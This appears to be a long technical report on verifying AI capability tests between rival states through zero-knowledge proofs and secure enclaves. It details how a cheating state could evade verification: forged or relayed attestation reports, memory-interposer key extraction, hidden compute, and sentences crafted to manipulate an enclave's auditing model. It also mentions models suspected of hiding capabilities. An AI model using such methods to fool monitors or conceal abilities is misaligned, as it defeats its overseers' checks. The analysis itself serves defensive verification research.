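A Lean proof can also be correct and still prove the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem was true only in the sense that it applied to nothing. A soundness theorem could fail in the same way if it assumed something about provers that no real prover satisfies.

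In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes similar errors. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, used Claude to formalise VEIL, a method for adding zero-knowledge to hash-based proofs. Claude's draft definitions gave the cheating prover less information than a real one would have, so a theorem based on them would have covered only provers weaker than real ones. Dalal had to find such mistakes by reading, and estimates that checking a full protocol can mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean. The exercise was still worthwhile because it exposed an error in the original paper, which had claimed perfect secrecy for a protocol that was only statistically secret, meaning it could leak a negligible amount.

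Formal verification is getting easier. Formalising VEIL took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with the usual ten times. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) covers GKR, a protocol that Sable uses for lookups, and cites several Lean projects on proof systems. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Proofs about compiled code address the gap that FlashProve's developers warn about, but people still have to check that these are the right properties to prove.

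The newest systems have not yet been verified as fully. Sable has tests but no machine-checked proof. Song labels each claim about FlashProve-Next as proved, machine-checked, assumed, measured, estimated or open. The open claims include that its fastest prover hides everything it should, and State A would want a proof of this before using that prover on secret weights.

### AI-found attacks and what they affect

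In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Neither Sable nor FlashProve assumes it. An attacker could write the search for a SHA-256 collision as a 3-SAT problem with something like 100,000 variables, but even an algorithm that took only 2^√*n* steps for *n* variables would need about 2³¹⁶ steps, far more than the 2¹²⁸ of the ordinary search. The refutation does weaken the case for trusting an assumption because nobody has refuted it. Most experts had believed the hypothesis on that basis, and they believe in hash functions for much the same reason.

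AI systems have also attacked cryptography directly. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Claude found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Later Anthropic papers describe theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms based on lattices, a mathematical structure that Sable and FlashProve do not use.

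The most relevant findings are secret. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that neither they nor the US government has named the affected standards or said whether the attacks weaken them or break them completely.

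Official descriptions of the discoveries differ in tone. The National Security Agency called them "a significant threat" on the same day that it and two other agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the technical chief of Britain's cyber agency, who called the discovery new and valid.

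| What State B must believe | Systems that need it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find collisions in SHA-256, BLAKE2b or BLAKE3 | Sable, FlashProve | No published break |
| Hashes are good enough as random challenges | Sable, FlashProve | 2025 attack, if the attacker chooses the computation |
| Reed–Solomon codes catch altered data at the assumed rate | Sable, FlashProve | Proven bounds stand; strongest conjectures are false |
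| Elliptic-curve problems are hard | Pairing-based systems such as zkLLM | Unknown; the secret findings may or may not concern them |

The exemption for NIST's post-quantum standards is mildly reassuring about hash functions. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, is a signature scheme built entirely from NIST's hash functions, so a severe break of SHA-256 would probably have affected it. However, its designers avoided relying on collision resistance, which the weight commitments need. BLAKE2b and BLAKE3 are not NIST standards, so the exemption is not evidence about their security.

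### Why a rival may discount a valid proof

The US government knows what the weaknesses are, and most other governments do not. A state that doesn't know them has to consider that an American prover may have an attack on the proof system too. If State B thinks there is a 2% chance that State A can forge proofs, the 2⁻¹⁰³ no longer matters, because a false claim could get through with a probability of up to 2%. A forged proof could look just like an honest one, so State A could use its attack without revealing it. The United States has reason to suspect foreign provers as well, since the companies themselves point out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

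The joint statement argues that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Those attempts build more trust when they are public. A foreign state gains no extra confidence when a secret attack fails, but if one succeeds, it has reason to worry about every system nobody has mentioned. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from developing attacks on widely used cryptography, which may make it harder for State B to use those models to test a proof system.

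The cryptographer Matthew Green was more hopeful in July. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green argues that people could gain real confidence in the hard problems that survive AI attacks, unless the attacks undermine all hard problems or we live in "Minicrypt". In that hypothetical world, secure hash functions may exist but public-key encryption does not. Hash-based proofs have a good chance of surviving there, while pairing-based ones would probably fail. Green also warns in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that some AI-found attacks are hard to check, because even a Lean proof depends on how someone worded the theorem.

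### Limiting the damage from an unknown attack

*Conservative parameters* are the easiest precaution. Longer hashes, larger fields and proven code bounds protect against attacks that make cheating somewhat easier, but they do little against a flaw that makes the number of attempts irrelevant, such as the one exploited in the 2025 attack.

State A could also prove the same result in several independent systems, so that a forger would have to break all of them. Using two systems roughly doubles the computation. Sable and FlashProve would be a poor pair, because both use Reed–Solomon codes and related hash functions. A better second system would use SHA-256 or SHA-3, a different kind of error-correcting code, and software from another team, preferably one in State B. Both systems would have to prove the result for the same integer surrogate. However, a leak in either system would be enough to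 expose State A's weights.

Re-proving deals with attacks that come to light later. State A keeps the weights, questions, answers and random values, and State B keeps the commitments. If someone breaks the proof system, State A uses a new one to prove the old result again. A state that forges a result with a secret attack therefore risks being unable to defend it once the attack is public. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes the same division of storage for records of what ran on a prover's hardware, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would have developers give at least one independent body a commitment to every saved version of a model.

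Re-proving works only if the original commitment still binds State A. If State A could already find collisions when it committed, it could have prepared two models with the same hash. Committing with two unrelated hash functions makes this much harder. If collisions become possible only afterwards, the old commitment is safer, because State A would have to find a second model that matches the existing hash. Cryptographers have been able to produce MD5 collisions since 2004 but still have no practical way to match a given MD5 hash. Secrecy is harder to restore, because State B keeps every proof it has received, and a later attack on the hiding method might let it extract information about the weights.

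## How a secure enclave attests an evaluation

An enclave runs the model at close to normal speed and signs the result, but does not produce a proof of the calculation. State B accepts the result if it trusts the chip that signed it. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the hardware disables debugging features that could monitor or alter the program inside. Early enclaves protected one small program, but newer AMD and Intel processors can protect a *confidential virtual machine*, a complete simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary AI software runs inside it with few changes.

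### One run from start to finish

Suppose State A hosts the 400-item test on its own machine, and 217 passes count as a crossing. The two states first agree on the software, including the operating system, the program that runs the model, the harness and the grading code. Each state reads the source code, compiles it and hashes the result. Both must get the same file, because a hash identifies a compiled program without showing which source code it came from. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that repeatable builds are not yet the norm, and that a common alternative is a trusted build service such as GitHub Actions. Neither state is likely to trust a service in the other's territory, so they would have to make the build repeatable.

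State A then starts the enclave. At each stage of the start-up, the machine hashes the next piece of software before running it and updates a protected register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value, called the *measurement*, depends on every component and on their order. A malicious program that starts later can add to the register but cannot restore the approved value, because it would have to find an input that hashes to a chosen value.

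The enclave next creates a public key for receiving secrets and a private key that never leaves its memory. State A and State B each send a fresh random number as a challenge. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the public key and both challenges. The challenges show that the report is new.

Both states check that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches the agreed value, and that the firmware has no known security holes. State A needs these checks as much as State B does, because an altered program could send State A's model weights to an outside server.

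The two sides send their secrets to the enclave only after attestation succeeds. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, each side encrypts its data and sends the decryption key, itself encrypted so that only the enclave's private key can unlock it. Commercial systems work similarly. In a design NVIDIA describes, the model stays encrypted until attestation succeeds, and a *key broker* then releases the decryption key into protected memory. A treaty test would need two brokers, one for State A to release the key to the weights and one for State B to release the key to the test.

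The enclave decrypts the weights and the test, hashes them and stops if either hash differs from C_W or C_T. Otherwise it uses ρ to draw 400 items, runs the model, grades the answers and compares the number of passes with 217. The processor signs a second report with the measurement, both commitments, ρ, τ and a yes-or-no result. The enclave publishes that report, shuts down and erases its memory. State A's staff never see the questions, although the machine is in their building, and State B never sees the weights or the answers.

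State A can still observe how long the run took, which gives a rough idea of how much the model wrote. The enclave should therefore release its verdict at a time both sides fixed in advance.

### What the signed report covers

The report ties a verdict to a program and its inputs, but State B has to judge whether the program is a good test. In the experiments by Schnabl and colleagues, the software skipped every prompt that was too long for the model's context window. This was sensible in a feasibility study, but in a treaty test the same rule could drop the hardest questions and the signed report would still be valid.

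Some settings can change a program's behaviour without changing its code. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave design in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. The measurement has to include any feature flags, environment variables and start-up options that could affect the result. If the maximum answer length were left out of the measurement, State A could cut it to ten tokens and make a capable model fail nearly every question.

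The hash of the weights can have a similar gap. A model file contains numbers and instructions for arranging them into layers. If State A hashes only the numbers, perhaps to keep the architecture secret, it can later rearrange them into a different model with the same hash, without breaking the hash function.

The measurement also describes the software only as it was at launch, so someone who broke into the running system could replace a file afterwards. Designers reduce this risk by leaving out software the test does not need, such as remote login. In one commercial design that Gloria Z describes, a small program runs first, enforces a configuration file that the measurement covers, and collects reports from the attached graphics chips.

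Finally, each report covers only one enclave. The same machine could run another model in a second, unmonitored virtual machine. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. An owner who hid 1% of that capacity could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days while every attested enclave showed permitted work.

### The Attestable Audits prototype

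*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed verifiable audits as an unsolved problem. It predicted that the overhead of running everything in enclaves would limit such audits to a few critical systems. A year later, Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and measured the overhead.

Their threat model includes an attacker who can intercept, alter or forge network messages. It also includes one with administrator rights and physical access, who can copy the machine's memory, return a virtual machine to an earlier state, or infer information from side effects such as timing. The design relies on the hardware to stop these attacks, but the experiments did not test whether it does. The threat model leaves out denial of service, which matters more under a treaty because State A controls the power supply and can end any run it dislikes.

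The design also lets anyone rebuild and inspect the evaluation software, and it keeps nothing between sessions. After the audit, the deployed model also runs in an enclave, which checks the weights against the audited hash and signs each reply together with the audit result, so a user can confirm that the reply came from the audited model.

The prototype ran the model in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, on ordinary processor cores without a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues tested the 4-bit copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (prompts that may draw toxic replies). They repeated the tests on two unprotected processors and on a graphics chip with the 16-bit model.

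| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Summary similarity score | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| Unprotected, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| Unprotected, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 0.49 | 1.7% |
| L40S graphics chip | 202 | $0.12 | 0.58 | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10% compared with the same number of unprotected cores. It doubled the cost mainly because the host system needed its own cores, so Schnabl and colleagues had to rent an 8-core machine to give the enclave four. Most of the remaining gap came from the enclave's lack of a graphics chip. The paper's headline cost figure of 21.7 times is for an unprotected processor relative to the graphics chip. On the same figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip and was 110 times slower.

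At this rate, the billion-token test would cost $58,000 and take one machine 17 years. Solberg's Sable could prove the same number of tokens for a model four times as large for about $15,600. An enclave that runs only on ordinary processors is therefore a poor choice for a large test, even compared with a zero-knowledge proof.

A treaty version would need to address two details of the prototype. The settings fixed the random seed for each task, but the MMLU scores still varied between processor set-ups, so State B could not count on getting the same score by repeating a run. The paper also describes an attestation that binds the model and the test to the result, but its pseudocode has the processor sign only the hashes of the model and the test, and the score is sent separately. If software followed the pseudocode literally, State A could attach a different score to a genuine signature.

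### Audits with several parties and steps

The Schnabl protocol has one provider, one auditor and one main computation, but a real evaluation may involve more parties and computations. State A might convert its weights to another format, a third state might add questions, and an outside expert might supply the grader. According to *Cove*, earlier systems used a new protocol for each of these arrangements and had to re-establish the whole chain of trust each time.

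*Cove* treats each attested computation as a reusable block and joins blocks into longer workflows. For a treaty test, one enclave could convert the weights and sign the hashes of the original and the converted copy. A second enclave could check the question bank for duplicates and sign its hash. A third could accept only weights and questions that match the signed hashes, run the test and release the verdict. If another state joined with its own questions, the parties could add a block without changing the others. The open-source version runs on Intel's confidential virtual machines through a cloud service.

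A simple program can't answer some of the questions State B cares about. For example, State B may want to know whether State A trained its model on material that reveals the secret test questions, perhaps paraphrased or translated. The evidence is in State A's training records, which State B is not allowed to read. One proposed solution is an *auditor in a box*, an open-weight language model that runs inside the enclave and reads both sides' private material. The two states first sign a plan that fixes the inputs, prompts, code and permitted output. A short conventional program then blocks any other output. If the plan permits only a yes or no, each run can leak at most one bit through its output, even if someone manipulates the model.

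The main weakness of this design is that State A can manipulate the auditing model. Because the model is public, State A can test sentences on its own copy until it finds one that makes the model answer "no" when hidden in the training records. To counter this, the plan could name several models and have one chosen at random after State A has committed to its records, so that the hidden sentence would have to work on all of them. Each state could also add a secret filter that checks for such tricks and can only raise an alarm. A wrong accusation is easier to fix, because State A can submit further evidence and have the enclave examine it under a prompt that both sides signed. However, the auditor reads only the records it receives, and State A could leave out the incriminating ones.

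OpenMined, which ran the pilots with Anthropic's staff and Google, has also worked on how the parties reach such an agreement. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of that work, reports that participants were interested in enclaves but found that certificates and isolation did little to help institutions negotiate trust. The resulting prototypes put an evaluation's purpose, rules and negotiation into one shared project, with voting tools that give each party a veto. Rival states would need something similar, since their officials would have to approve a measurement that few of them could check personally. Schnabl and colleagues say that OpenMined's 2023 enclave evaluation lacked generality and reproducibility.

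### Extending the enclave to AI accelerators

A processor's enclave does not automatically cover the graphics chips (GPUs) that run most of a large model's computation, because they have their own cores and memory. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. In this mode, the processor and GPU encrypt data passing between them, and the GPU can attest to its own identity and firmware.

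NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains the process for the newer Blackwell chips. The factory fuses a private signing key into each GPU, where software cannot read it. Before any secrets enter the enclave, a verification service compares the reports from the GPU and the processor with a list of known-good values. State B therefore has to trust two manufacturers, NVIDIA for the GPU and either Intel or AMD for the processor. It would also want to run the comparison itself, because the standard service belongs to NVIDIA.

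Connecting the parts securely used to require custom code. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype that links a user's computer to an H100 GPU and an AMD processor. No existing code covered the whole path, so the researchers wrote their own key exchange and attestation steps.

The technology now supports several GPUs, although Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of such support as a limit. A mode called Protected PCIe covers NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper machines, and Blackwell machines encrypt the fast links among as many as eight GPUs. NVIDIA measured a throughput loss of 1.0% to 7.5% with a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on a Blackwell machine. Schnabl and colleagues had expected a GPU version of their prototype to have an overhead of about five times.

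Independent measurements vary more. Tinfoil (2026), which rents out enclaves, found that confidential mode on Blackwell added about 1% to the time between tokens when the software was designed for it and about 30% when it was not. With few simultaneous requests, the time could more than double. Training slowed by 18% to 32%, which matters if State B wants to train the model further inside the enclave to test for hidden abilities.

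Most of this delay comes from communication between the processor and the GPU, since the GPU calculates at full speed. Phala, another confidential computing provider, traced 1.54 seconds of a 1.56-second slowdown to 1,138 calls that reserve memory and copy data. Each call took 44 times as long as usual. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost performance, and a software patch recovered up to 92%.

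The same bottleneck affects evaluators who record a model's internal activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma report a test in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. Confidential mode slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% when the evaluators recorded its activations. Normally, the GPU replays a stored sequence of hundreds of operations after a single instruction from the processor. The recording tool switches this off, so the processor has to send a separate instruction for each operation across the encrypted link.

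A 33% slowdown is worth accepting for signals that provide evidence the model's answers alone can't. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes giving evaluators such signals inside an enclave, without showing them the weights, to help them find suppressed capabilities and hidden mechanisms. This would be useful for a claim that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, where State B suspects that it is holding back. The paper describes today's confidential hardware as ready for production, but the layer that exposes the signals and limits what leaves the enclave still has to be built and tested.

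### Models that fill a rack

A model with two trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at one byte per weight. An eight-GPU Blackwell machine has only slightly more GPU memory than that, and the model also needs space for the intermediate results it stores while processing long texts. A larger model, or the same one at two bytes per weight, has to run on more than one such machine.

According to NVIDIA, its next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 rack protects 72 GPUs, 36 processors and their connections as a single security domain. The rack could hold several copies of a two-trillion-parameter model, so the amount of protected memory may soon stop being the main obstacle.

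Checking all of that hardware is harder, because State B would need evidence from 108 chips and the switches between them, and would have to confirm that they were all connected to one another during the run. If State A slipped one unprotected GPU into the group, that chip could read part of the weights and change the numbers passing through it. In a June talk at an industry conference (CC Summit, 2026), NVIDIA said that attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system is a challenge, and presented its approach for several machines. If a chip fails during a week-long test, its replacement must also pass attestation before it receives any keys.

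Frontier developers also write much of the software that spreads a model over so many chips, and they regard it as a trade secret. State B cannot approve a measurement for code it has not read. If the secret code runs in a sandbox, as private model code does in Schnabl and colleagues' design, State B needs to read only the software around the sandbox. But for a rack-sized model, the secret code may have to control the network and the GPUs directly, which would make it much harder to isolate.

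Commercial demand funds much of this development, but the resulting products guard against a different adversary. On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes as a way for frontier developers to run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. The developer operates and verifies the system, while the data centre's owner is outside the trusted boundary. In a treaty test, the developer may want to cheat, so State B would need its own right to check the machine and approve its software.

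### Enclaves compared with proofs

| | FlashProve and Sable | Enclave with GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Added computation or delay | 41 to 94 times the original run | About 1% to over 100% |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | As long as the serving software allows |
| Model tested | Integer surrogate | The original model |
| Who can read the questions | The prover | Nobody outside the enclave |
| What State B must trust | Hash functions, codes and the verifier's software | Chip makers, firmware, physical protection and the approved software |

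If confidential mode reduced throughput by 7.5%, the billion-token test would take about 38 H100-hours instead of about 35, compared with 2,500 for FlashProve's proofs. Even if confidential mode doubled the running time, State A could repeat the test more than thirty times with the GPU time needed for one set of proofs. The enclave could also run the million-token agent tasks that are too long for any current prover.

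Enclaves are much more flexible because they run ordinary programs. The model can use floating-point arithmetic and sample its answers at random, and a second model can grade them. A coding task can compile software or attack a simulated company network without needing a special proof for each tool. But all of these programs must run inside an attested enclave. Gloria Z describes a software assistant that runs in a Nitro Enclave but sends its prompts to Claude over the internet. The attestation covers the assistant but not Claude. This is another reason to run a treaty test without an outside connection.

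The enclave also lets the test questions be reused, whereas a zero-knowledge proof uses up the questions drawn for it. If the enclave works, State B can use the same question bank for many models and include questions too dangerous to show to State A. If State A breaks the enclave, it can read the questions and train on them without State B noticing.

If a proof system fails, State A can prove the old result again with a new proof system. It can't renew an enclave's report this way, so it would have to rerun the test on the stored weights and questions, and random sampling could change a close result. If a signing key leaks, a public log shows which reports existed before the leak became known.

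Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. As with two proof systems, this protects the verdict but creates more ways for the secrets to leak. State B gains little if it distrusts all the manufacturers, because anyone who controls a manufacturer's certification key can sign a valid report without having the chip, as Gloria Z points out.

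## How enclave attestation fails when the owner of the machine is a state

An enclave protects a customer's data from the company that runs the machine, but only if that company leaves the hardware alone. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, describes a customer who distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the software but trusts it not to tap the memory, disturb the chip's voltage or open its casing. The customer also trusts AMD to have built no backdoor into the chip, to guard its root keys, and to write firmware that nobody can exploit.

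In a treaty test, State A takes the cloud company's place and is the party State B suspects. State A owns the building and pays the technicians. It can buy a hundred identical machines, ruin most of them while practising attacks, and start years before the first inspector arrives. If the chip's manufacturer is a domestic company, State A may also be able to give it orders. Gloria Z therefore includes physical attacks, side channels and vendor collusion among the threats to a treaty, and calls key extraction through the memory connection "relatively low-hanging fruit".

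If State A can forge attestation reports, it can give State B any verdict it likes. If it can only read the protected memory, the current verdict is still genuine, but State A can see State B's questions.

### The memory attacks of 2025 and 2026

A server processor keeps most of an enclave's data in separate memory modules and encrypts the data before it leaves the chip. In autumn 2025 researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on this encrypted memory. Each uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Another attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. In the table, DDR4 is the older type of server memory and DDR5 the current one.

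| Attack | Memory | Enclaves affected | What the researchers obtained | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Attestation keys | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Read and write access to SGX memory; false SEV-SNP attestation | Under $50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine | Under $1,000 |
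| DDRop | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | On TDX, forged launch measurements and access to protected memory | $159 in parts |

The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks only observe encrypted memory traffic. The processors encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and enough repeats can reveal a secret key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) calls deterministic encryption a step back from Intel's older enclaves for personal computers. Intel gave up the stronger protection to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

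The other two attacks interfere with the memory. Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same location (Keysight, 2025). DDRop makes the memory discard new data, so the processor reads the old data. The old data still decrypts properly, and the processor cannot check whether it is current.

Chuang and colleagues took their keys from Intel machines that had passed as fully up to date. With such a key they could sign reports for programs that ran without protection. They also presented a report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as if it came from their own. State A could likewise run any program on an ordinary server and send State B a report with the agreed measurement, both commitments and both fresh challenges.

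*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require a stolen key. The researchers gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted program, and the processor produced a valid report for it. State A could disguise an altered harness this way, and State B would have no leaked key to look for. The researchers also switched another virtual machine into a debugging mode that exposed its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, and afterwards they restored the original data so that the victim machine kept running without detecting the change. The attack requires control of the host software and brief, one-time physical access to the machine, both of which State A has by default.

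The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption was never meant to resist WireTap and Battering RAM, and declined to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel (2025) kept the same position when TEE.fail extended the attack to newer Xeon processors. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report from the KU Leuven researchers behind Battering RAM. This position is reasonable for a cloud business that controls physical access to its machines, but for a treaty it amounts to advice from the manufacturers not to rely on their products when the machine's owner is the adversary.

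A software update won't fix the problem either. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors that way. Intel recommended a stronger integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop's forged measurement works in that mode too. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel is retiring SGX in favour of TDX, which TEE.fail and DDRop both broke.

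### Attacks through software and firmware

State A also controls the host software, and on AMD processors that alone was enough for several attacks in 2026. Fabricked misdirects the processor's internal memory traffic during start-up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, it gives a malicious host full access to a protected virtual machine, can forge attestation reports, and works every time. *Mior* (2026) describes a second attack through the Infinity Fabric, in which the processor's start-up checks pass while critical memory protections remain inactive, and the host can again forge reports. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can sample data from inside the processor, partly because AMD's fixes for an earlier attack left gaps.

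State B can refuse reports from old firmware, since each report includes the firmware version. AMD makes the version harder to fake by deriving the signing key partly from it. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed of these keys from EPYC Milan, AMD's server processors from 2021. Anyone with the seed can derive the key for the newest version and sign reports that appear to come from an updated machine.

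Vendors do repair flaws that new firmware can fix. In December 2025 AMD released fixes for a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on its security processor, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places the attack outside the threat model. But a repair protects only later tests. If the states ran a test in March and researchers published a flaw in September, State B could not tell whether State A had known about it in March.

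AMD signs its reports with ECDSA, a signature scheme that relies on elliptic curves. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding may or may not affect elliptic curves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that if a scheme built into the hardware fails, the owner has to replace the hardware.

### Relayed reports and tampered machines

The fresh challenge in each report stops State A from replaying an old report, but it doesn't always stop State A from relaying a new one. Suppose State A has one intact enclave and one machine whose memory it can read. It can have the intact enclave answer State B's challenge, then send State B's questions to the other machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found this problem in a widely used protocol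 for connecting to enclaves. The protocol checks which software is running but not which machine is running it. The researchers tested seven methods of tying a report to its connection, and none prevented a relay.

In the evaluation protocol described earlier, the signed report includes the enclave's public key, which prevents a simple relay attack. Including the key does not help if State A has extracted the signing key of any machine that State B would accept. State B should therefore accept reports only from particular processors that the two states named in advance.

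*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation issue a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it keeps. The verifier then compares that identifier with the one in the report. The check takes about five milliseconds and is designed for Intel, AMD and Arm enclaves. It rejects a report from any other machine, even one whose key an attacker has stolen. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) has the same aim but uses an additional security chip to tie the enclave to a known data centre.

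Sakurai's design assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the organisation's machines. If State A is the organisation, the certificate proves only that the machine belongs to State A, which is what worried State B in the first place. The certificates would be better evidence if a joint body issued them for a few processors that it had locked away.

Even then, someone may have tampered with a processor or its memory before the joint body received it. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers believe attackers could alter memory modules during manufacture or shipping. State B might do this to a machine on its way to State A in order to copy the weights. State A could use an interposer to extract a signing key months before the test and then remove the device, so inspectors would find ordinary hardware.

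### Whose company signs

A manufacturer can sign a false report without attacking the chip because, as Sakurai points out, it knows either the signing key or the secret behind it. If the manufacturer's home government ordered it to sign a report for a test that never took place, the report would look like any other, and the machine would show no trace of tampering.

Governments have tried to compel signatures before. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the lock on an iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. That dispute was public, but a national security order might be secret. In China, the National Intelligence Law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work.

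What a report is worth therefore depends on who made the chip as well as on who holds it.

| Owner of the model and machine | Chip maker | What the other state fears most | What the owner fears most |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American | Washington orders the maker to sign a false report | An ordinary flaw in the chip |
| United States | Chinese | American technicians extract the signing key | A backdoor that leaks the weights to China |
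| China | American | Chinese technicians extract the signing key | A backdoor that leaks the weights to the United States |
| China | Chinese | Beijing orders the maker to sign a false report | An ordinary flaw in the chip |

China would trust an American model's score signed with an American company's key only slightly more than a written assurance from Washington. The signature adds some assurance because faking the score would require help from people at the company, one of whom might talk. The United States would have the same doubts about a report from a Chinese accelerator, and would also worry that Beijing could read the American test questions inside the accelerator.

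Using the other country's chips does not solve the problem. If China tested its model on an American chip, the United States could trust the maker but not the technicians with physical access to the chip, and China would have to load its weights onto hardware it suspects. China's internet regulator has already shown such suspicion, summoning NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. NVIDIA denied building any backdoors.

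The enclaves researchers have studied most come from three American companies, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Sakurai could find no production hardware for Arm's competing design. The long list of published attacks on American chips exists partly because researchers have studied them more. If outside researchers had less access to a Chinese accelerator, a shorter list of known flaws would not show that it was safer.

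Using chips from several vendors is the obvious remedy, but it protects the other state only if the prover cannot tamper with that state's machine. Gloria Z considers it unacceptable to rely only on vendors from one country. The two states could run the test on an American machine and a Chinese one, and accept the verdict only if both reports agreed. But if the United States is the prover, it can order the American company to sign, and it can attack the memory of the Chinese machine, which is in an American building.

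### Ways to harden an enclave

Most of the remedies therefore start by keeping State A away from the hardware. The industry's remedy is *guarded sites*. Intel advises anyone relying on an enclave to consider how well its owner protects the machine. In a treaty test, guards from both states would have to watch the machine continuously from the moment they checked it, because someone could install an interposer in one short visit.

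A *tamper-evident enclosure* reduces the need for guards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which sensors in a sealed case detect an intrusion, erase the secrets inside and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The designers expect that high physical security could take several years to achieve. A rack of GPUs is also hard to seal because power, cooling and network connections must pass through the case.

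A seal that only records an intrusion can still protect a verdict, as long as State B inspects the seal before accepting the result, but it can't protect the test questions, which State A would already have read by the time anyone noticed. The treaty would also need a rule for damaged seals, or State A could break one and claim it was an accident whenever it expected an unfavourable verdict.

*Open hardware designs* address the suspicion that the maker hid something in the chip. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for a root of trust, and notes that commercial products such as Chromebooks already include some open silicon. Engineers from both states could study every circuit, but they would still need to know that the factory had built the published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip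 with its design files as an unsolved research problem.

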